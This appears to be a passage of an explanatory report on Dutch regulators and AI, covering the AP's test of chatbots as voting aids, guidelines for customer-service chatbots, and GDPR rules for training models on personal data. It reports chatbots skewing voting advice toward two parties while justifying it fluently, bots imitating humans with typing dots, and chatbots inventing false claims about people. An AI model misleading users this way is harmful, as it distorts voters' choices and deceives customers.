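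The AP derived voter profiles from the voting aids, as Firstpost reported from Politico, so it already knew each profile's best match. It gave the chatbots 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025). A chatbot got a profile right if it ranked that profile's party first. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) instead reports 1,500 fictitious profiles, for which the chatbots had to name their top three parties. The 2023 election had brought 15 parties into parliament, so 200 profiles each would make 3,000, twice as many. Perhaps the AP drew 1,500 from each voting aid.

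The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80 percent. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the overall shares as about 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. D66, SP, VVD and the animal rights party PvdD came first much less often. BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never did, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

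If every party had the same number of profiles and the chatbots had matched them all correctly, the two parties would have shared two fifteenths of the first places, or about 13%. They had won 62 of the 150 seats in 2023, or about 41%, and the chatbots named them more often than advice in proportion to seats would have.

| | First places for PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together |
|---|---|
| Every profile matched to its own party | about 13% |
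| Advice in proportion to seats won in 2023 | about 41% |
| The four chatbots | over 56% |
| The most one-sided chatbot | over 80% |

The AP said the chatbots gave a "highly distorted and polarised view" of politics. The French news agency AFP likewise reported in *Don't ask AI how to vote, Dutch watchdog says ahead of elections* (Daily Sabah, 2025) that the advice tended towards the left or the far right. The parties that dropped out of the advice included D66, which became the largest party at the election eight days later, and the CDA, which won 18 seats.

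In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025), Verdier said of chatbots that "as voting aids they routinely miss the mark". Voters might unknowingly get advice to choose a party that did not suit them best, which she said affected the integrity of free and fair elections. She asked the providers to prevent their systems from giving any voting advice.

### Bias without a culprit

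The AP said the chatbots' advice was clearly biased, though not deliberately so, as the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA also noted. It did not accuse the companies of steering voters. According to the AP, the chatbots were not built as voting aids. Their answers draw on training data that outsiders cannot check and on information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date.

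A language model composes an answer by predicting which words are likely to follow. If its training texts mention one party far more often than another in discussions of immigration, the model will tend to name that party in response to a profile with strict views on immigration, even if the other party's manifesto fits better. It can do this without comparing the profile with any manifesto. It can then justify its answer fluently, and the user cannot see that it made no comparison.

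The test measured only the chatbots' answers, not their cause, so it can't prove this explanation, but the pattern supports it. A company that wanted to influence the election would be unlikely to promote both the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, which disagree on almost everything. Unintended bias can still mislead voters who follow the chatbots' advice, and a company can't fix it just by deciding to be fair.

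The AP argued that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency. But the Act's high-risk list covers systems intended to influence how people vote, so a company can object that it intends its chatbot for general use and never offered it as a voting aid. The Digital Omnibus has also delayed those requirements until December 2027.

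### What the voting test leaves open

The comparison favours StemWijzer and Kieskompas because the AP built the profiles from their material, so the voting aids were almost certain to do well. The test therefore shows that the chatbots could not reproduce a transparent match between views and party positions, but not that the party at the top of StemWijzer is the best choice for a given person. The AP stresses that the voting aids show where the parties stand and which ones fit the user's preferences, and do not give voting advice.

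Real voters also rarely give a chatbot a complete set of political positions. They may mention two worries about housing and ask what to do, or ask how two manifestos differ. With so little information, a chatbot can even more easily default to the parties it mentions most, so the AP's complete profiles may well have made the chatbots' task easier. The 56 percent figure doesn't measure how well chatbots answer factual questions about one party's programme, however, and the AP acknowledged that they can make election information more accessible.

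In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), about one in three respondents aged 18 to 34 were open to asking AI for voting advice. In that group, 17.2 percent said they were likely to ask and another 18.6 percent said they might. Among those aged 55 and over, 5.9 percent were likely to and 9.9 percent might. These figures measure intentions to ask for advice and don't show how many people would follow it.

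The AP's press release contains no reply from the four companies. Their later conduct suggests that they see the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have all been trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases. This is close to what Verdier had asked for, but it works imperfectly at best. A voter in Los Angeles photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and when it declined, she asked a more specific question.

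### Newer tests of voting advice

The companies have replaced the models that the AP tested in October 2025, so its percentages do not reliably describe today's chatbots. Several later findings suggest that the underlying problem persisted.

Before the Dutch municipal elections of 2026, the AP tested five models, adding Claude to the original four. Less than one percent of the recommendations mentioned a specific local party, according to Beeble, a company blog. Local parties exist in only one municipality and often win a large share of its vote. The AP's explanation is especially plausible here because far less text exists about a party in one town than about the PVV.

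Building a voting aid on top of a chatbot does not solve this. In answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the responsible minister discussed keus.nl, a voting aid built on Claude. The minister also cited a report by the broadcaster RTV Utrecht about a voting aid that recommended parties that were not standing. The minister considered the answers unreliable even with very strict instructions, because the model draws on language patterns and not on election information that experts have validated. Partly because of the AP's report, the minister had begun talks with companies that offer language models and was examining whether the government could and should play a role.

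Researchers at CAISA, Denmark's national centre for AI in society, reached a similar conclusion. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) presents their April 2026 research brief, which found that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favor certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. The researchers consider these chatbots unsuitable for election advice. Their work comes from another country with many parties, half a year after the AP's test. It cannot confirm the Dutch percentages, but it makes them hard to dismiss as a quirk of one election or of the AP's method.

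### Customer service: a way to reach a human

People choose to use a companion app or ask ChatGPT about politics, but when they contact an energy supplier or a municipality, they get whatever chatbot the organisation has installed. On 2 October 2025 the AP and the ACM issued a joint position on these chatbots. According to bz.nl's summary, *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025), contact pages increasingly led straight to a chatbot instead of a telephone number or an email or postal address, and customers often got poorer or inaccurate answers.

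Some chatbots imitate a person by showing typing dots and delaying each answer. In an interview with the broadcaster EO, Wolfsen called this misleading and said people "are really being fooled". He also said that anyone who sells something must be reachable for customers. According to the same item, companies use chatbots because they are cheaper than staff, and a company that pays for good service risks pricing itself out of the market.

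The two authorities then set out to write guidelines. ACM invited businesses, public bodies and others to send their views to the DCA by 17 May 2026. In August the consumer organisation Consumentenbond published a poll of more than 10,000 people, nearly 90 percent of whom disliked the chatbots. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) reported that seven in ten of those who had used one got no answer to their question, and that many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee. A consumer organisation's panel may attract people with complaints, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a high failure rate.

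The draft appeared on 30 November 2026. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) quotes the two authorities jointly and names no speaker. The authorities warned that a bad chatbot can do more than irritate people, because someone in debt who gets no clear answer about a bill or a benefit can end up with more problems.

The draft has five principles. An organisation should make clear that the customer is talking to a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, make sure its information is correct, provide effective contact with an employee where necessary, and keep watching the risks. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) describes what this means in practice:

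- Customers should preferably be able to choose between the chatbot and an employee at the start. A separate button in the chat is an alternative.
- After failing to understand a question a few times, the chatbot should pass the customer on.
- Questions about illness, debt, a death or a divorce should go to a human straight away.
- Employees need not be available day and night, but the customer should get an answer within a reasonable time.
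- The chatbot should not ask for more personal data than it needs.

The authorities object to chatbots having human names, as two in three of the Dutch chatbots examined do, and to terms such as "virtual assistant". In research on municipal chatbots, only one answer in ten was correct. Welingelichte Kringen doesn't give the questions or the number of municipalities, so that figure needs caution, but if it is even roughly right, the chatbots are useless for people who need to know a deadline or a rule.

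The guidelines are not binding, and nobody will be fined for ignoring them, but they build on binding rules. A company that concludes contracts online must give a telephone number and an email address beforehand, online services must offer fast and direct contact, and an online platform's contact point may not consist solely of automated tools. A company that publishes its telephone number but uses a chatbot that repeatedly fails to help people may therefore satisfy the first rule while ignoring the guidelines. Because good service costs money, voluntary guidelines will probably have the least effect on the companies that cause the most trouble.

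Organisations and the public can comment until 11 January 2027, after which the authorities will publish a final version. In the meantime, customers who get stuck can report the company to ACM ConsuWijzer, the ACM's consumer desk. The ACM uses these reports to decide which companies to investigate, but the desk does not settle individual disputes.

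## May companies train generative AI on personal data?

In July 2026, Mur spoke for the AP when it published guidance on how the GDPR applies to generative AI. GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI* quotes her as saying that the technology can raise productivity and perhaps speed up the development of medicines, but that the scale and severity of the risks accelerate too. "Innovation is welcome, but it must be equipped with sturdy guardrails", she said. Searches found no other statement by her on generative AI. Wolfsen had already spoken of guardrails when the AP presented its vision on generative AI on 4 February 2026 (covered in Security Management's *AP*), so Mur was probably expressing the AP's position more than a view of her own.

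The AP's tone has softened over two years. In May 2024, Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulator Adopts Restrictive GDPR Position on Data Scraping Impacting AI Technologies* (2024) reported that the AP would in many cases treat the scraping of personal data by private organisations as a GDPR infringement. Dutch lawmakers and the European Commission criticised this position. A year later, in its consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Moving forward responsibly* (2025), the AP estimated that the vast majority of generative AI models fell short of the law, but saw a way to develop them lawfully. Its vision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), presents the possibility of lawful development before the difficulties. MLex's *GDPR obligations for gen-AI developers highlighted by Dutch data watchdog* (2026) reported on the July guidance on 14 July. The AP calls that guidance an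 initial interpretation. The legal reasoning below comes from the 2025 draft unless another source is named.

### Collecting text from the web

Applications such as chatbots run on foundation models, large general models that need enormous amounts of text. Developers get most of it by scraping, or copying web pages in bulk with software. They almost inevitably copy personal data too, such as a name in a club newsletter or a forum post about someone's illness.

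The GDPR requires a legal basis for training generative AI on personal data. Consent is impractical because a developer has no contact with the people whose data it scrapes. The AP therefore concluded that legitimate interest, which does not require consent, seemed to be the only basis available for scraping.

Developers must also tell people in advance what they will use the data for. If contacting everyone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR lets a developer publish the information on its website instead, but people who don't know that a company has copied their data have no reason to look there. The stated purpose has to be specific, which is difficult for a general model that other companies will adapt to uses the developer hasn't thought of.

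Sensitive data, such as health data, are the hardest part because Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing them unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, so it may cover a patient's own public blog but not a neighbour's post about the patient. The AP thought that posts like the neighbour's probably make up a small part of the collected data, but that collecting them is still unlawful.

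Search engines copy the same pages, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that they need to check for sensitive data only after someone asks for a removal. The AP decided that AI developers could not rely directly on this ruling. A search engine can delete a page from its index, but nobody can reliably remove one from a trained model. Developers would therefore have to check before they scrape, which is barely feasible for billions of pages.

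The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the AP and the other national regulators, has since taken a more workable line in its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, adopted on 7 July 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, incidental collection of sensitive data is not automatically unlawful under the draft if the developer can demonstrate concrete safeguards before, during and after training. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* lists precise collection criteria among these safeguards, along with excluding sites that are likely to hold sensitive information or that object to scraping. The guidelines also apply to companies that reuse data scraped by others, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). The consultation closed on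 30 October 2026, and the text may still change.

### The legitimate interest test, applied to Meta

Companies that rely on legitimate interest must have a lawful purpose, show that they need the personal data for it, and weigh their interest against the rights of the people concerned. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* explains that the EDPB wants companies to document this case by case and does not accept blanket assessments.

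Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to train its models on data from users in Europe unless they objected. According to government answers in Tweede Kamer (2025), the Irish data protection authority, which leads the supervision of Meta in the EU, raised concerns in June 2024 and asked Meta to pause. Meta postponed the training, gave users more information, simplified its objection form, and promised to filter the data and remove identifying details. The authority asked Meta to report on whether these measures worked.

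Meta can satisfy the first part of the test. Building a language model is a lawful purpose, and the Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024, in a case between the AP and the Dutch tennis association, that a commercial motive does not disqualify a purpose. The AP had taken a narrower view under Wolfsen. In *New chair of the Netherlands’ DPA*, privacy lawyers Meijer and Brand call his interpretation "ultra-strict" and say it caused major controversies.

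Necessity is harder to show. Meta can argue that a model learns everyday Dutch best from posts by Dutch people. But the model can learn the language from posts that don't show who wrote them, so Meta would have to explain why it could not remove more names or use fewer posts. In its draft, the AP gave considerable weight to narrow collection criteria and to anonymising data before training.

The balance depends partly on what people could expect. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* frames this as whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used to train an AI model, not just read by others. Someone who posted about a divorce in 2012 could hardly have expected that. Children's interests carry extra weight, so a network that included posts by minors would have a weaker case. An opt-out and good filtering count in the company's favour.

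Meta's safeguards give it an arguable case for training on the posts of adults who saw the notice and chose not to object. The case is much weaker for people who have no account but appear in a friend's post, since they will probably never see the objection form. It is also weaker for users who missed the notice. The opt-out includes people who do nothing in the training data, whereas a consent requirement would leave them out.

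An objection is much less effective once the model has been trained. On 23 May 2025 the AP warned users in a published notice that this was their last chance to object to Meta training AI on their data. A later set of answers in the Tweede Kamer cites the notice. Because Meta's lead supervisor is in Ireland, alerting Dutch users was one of the few things the AP could do quickly by itself.

### What a trained model retains

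Developers filter the collected text before training. The AP considers this the last point at which anyone can explicitly check which personal data go into the model. The filters are automatic and miss things.

Training then turns the text into weights, the numbers in which a model stores statistical patterns. A model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data word for word (regurgitation), even though no single weight holds someone's address. The AP therefore concluded that a model can contain personal data. The Irish authority had asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous, and the EDPB's opinion on AI models addresses this question (EDPB, 2025, Dutch text). The answer depends, among other things, on whether anyone could identify people from the model. If nobody can, and the developer can prove it, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself.

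In every other case, people keep their rights to see, correct and delete their data. A developer can search the training dataset for a name and remove the entries, but this does not change a model already trained on them. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", techniques for removing particular data from a trained model. In May 2025 the AP found that these techniques could not guarantee the result, so the only solution was to retrain the model without the data. Training takes weeks or months, and no company will repeat it for one request. The AP suggested replacing old models quickly, which means people who ask for deletion have to wait for the next version.

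Developers can also train a model not to give out personal data, or block answers that contain them. The AP thinks this helps, but the data remain in the model, so it does not replace deletion.

False statements cause a different problem. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a baker in Utrecht went to prison. If the claim was in the training data, the baker can demand its removal. If the model made it up, the damage to the baker is the same, but there is no entry to delete, and the AP reasoned in its draft that people cannot have such an invention corrected or deleted from the model. People still have some protection under the draft, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A company that uses the model must take all reasonable measures to prevent such errors and be able to prove that an invention did not come from the training data.

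### Using a model that someone else trained

Few Dutch organisations train a foundation model. Most buy access to one or adapt one with their own data. The AP, following the EDPB, wrote that a developer's violation does not automatically make an organisation's later use of the model unlawful. The organisation needs its own legal basis and has to assess how the developer obtained the data.

The draft contradicts itself on this point. If the assessment shows that the training data included sensitive data, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) says the organisation may not use the model unless the developer has verifiably anonymised it. But the AP also considered it plausible that foundation models contain unlawfully collected sensitive data. An organisation that investigates thoroughly could then use almost no models, while one that asks few questions could keep using them. The EDPB's emphasis on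 safeguards offers a way to resolve this, since it gives more weight to the developer's precautions than to the mere presence of sensitive data.

Requests for deletion are also hard to fulfil, because the organisation usually has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model. The AP proposed that the organisation's contract require the developer to give access to the training data or supply a new model without the data to be deleted. A large bank may be able to negotiate this, but a small municipality buying a standard product from an American company probably can't.

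Along with the July guidance, the AP published a checklist for organisations that want to buy or use generative AI. According to Digital Government's *Working with generative AI?* (2026), a Dutch government page, the checklist's key question is whether the application can work without personal data. If it can, the organisation using it avoids most of these difficulties.

### Patient data in a chatbot

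People also supply personal data when they use a chatbot. Users of companion apps share information about themselves, often in intimate detail, while employees may enter data about other people without their knowledge.

The AP has received several reports of data leaks that happened this way. In one case, a family doctor's assistant entered patients' data into a program based on ChatGPT, according to a DutchNews.nl report that PogoWasRight reposted. The technology company stored the data on its servers and could use them for training. The patients had given the information to their doctor for treatment, and the practice had lost control of it.

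An organisation must report a leak to the AP within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. It can't report a leak it doesn't know about, and an employee who pastes a patient's letter into a free chatbot for a summary may not realise that this is a leak, so the reported cases are probably a small part of the total.

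Companies may also want to train a model on their own customers' conversations. ECP's *Break-out sessie* (2025) summarises a workshop where AP staff discussed a fictitious case of this kind. The company used old customer service chats, which posed legal risks because customers had not been told. Asking for consent solves only part of the problem, because customers can withdraw it after the company has trained the model on their chats.

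A ban on all chatbots would be hard to enforce and would deprive employees of a useful tool. A contract that forbids the supplier to train on the input, combined with a clear rule about what staff may enter, deals with the greatest danger. The Dutch government takes a similar approach. Its April 2025 position, summarised in Rijkskennisinstituten's *Kader verantwoord gebruik generatieve AI RKI's*, allows for the use of generative AI, but civil servants should in principle not use chatbots on consumer terms.

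### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that training an AI model on personal data would count as a legitimate interest. The proposal is part of the same Digital Omnibus package as the amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it is a separate law and is not yet in force. Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026) reported that the member states backed it in the week before 26 October 2026.

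The Commission wants to simplify the EU's digital laws. Regulators already accept legitimate interest as a possible ground for training, but writing this into law would spare developers years of uncertainty about whether their assessment will hold up. That uncertainty hurts smaller European developers most, because they cannot afford the lawyers that Google or Meta can. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the proposals would also create an explicit ground for sensitive data that remain in a dataset by accident, if the developer has robust safeguards. This would address the problem the AP found hardest to solve.

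The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, objects that the change puts the profits of AI companies above a fundamental right. It says companies could use almost any personal data without asking, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. Schrems called the change the biggest gift member states had ever given to American technology companies. According to noyb, the law would assume that the company's interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

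The Commission's original text was less absolute, since it still allowed a person's interests to outweigh the company's and gave people an unconditional right to object. But noyb is right that an opt-out does little for people who don't know that a company holds their data. The companies with the largest stores of old data would also benefit most, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of helping smaller European competitors. The AP warned in its February vision that Europe was becoming dependent on outside suppliers as sensitive data accumulated in generative AI applications.

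The AP's guidance and the EDPB's draft guidelines both interpret the current GDPR, and neither would support an automatic assumption in the company's favour. The AP stressed that companies cannot always rely on legitimate interest to justify scraping. In March 2026, a Dutch parliamentary committee began seeking advice on the proposal's constitutional aspects, with particular attention to the legal grounds and Article 9, according to the Tweede Kamer.

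The European Parliament still has to adopt a position and then negotiate the final text with the member states and the Commission. If the law passes without meaningful limits, noyb hopes the Court of Justice will strike it down. Until a new law applies, companies must carry out the full test for each case.
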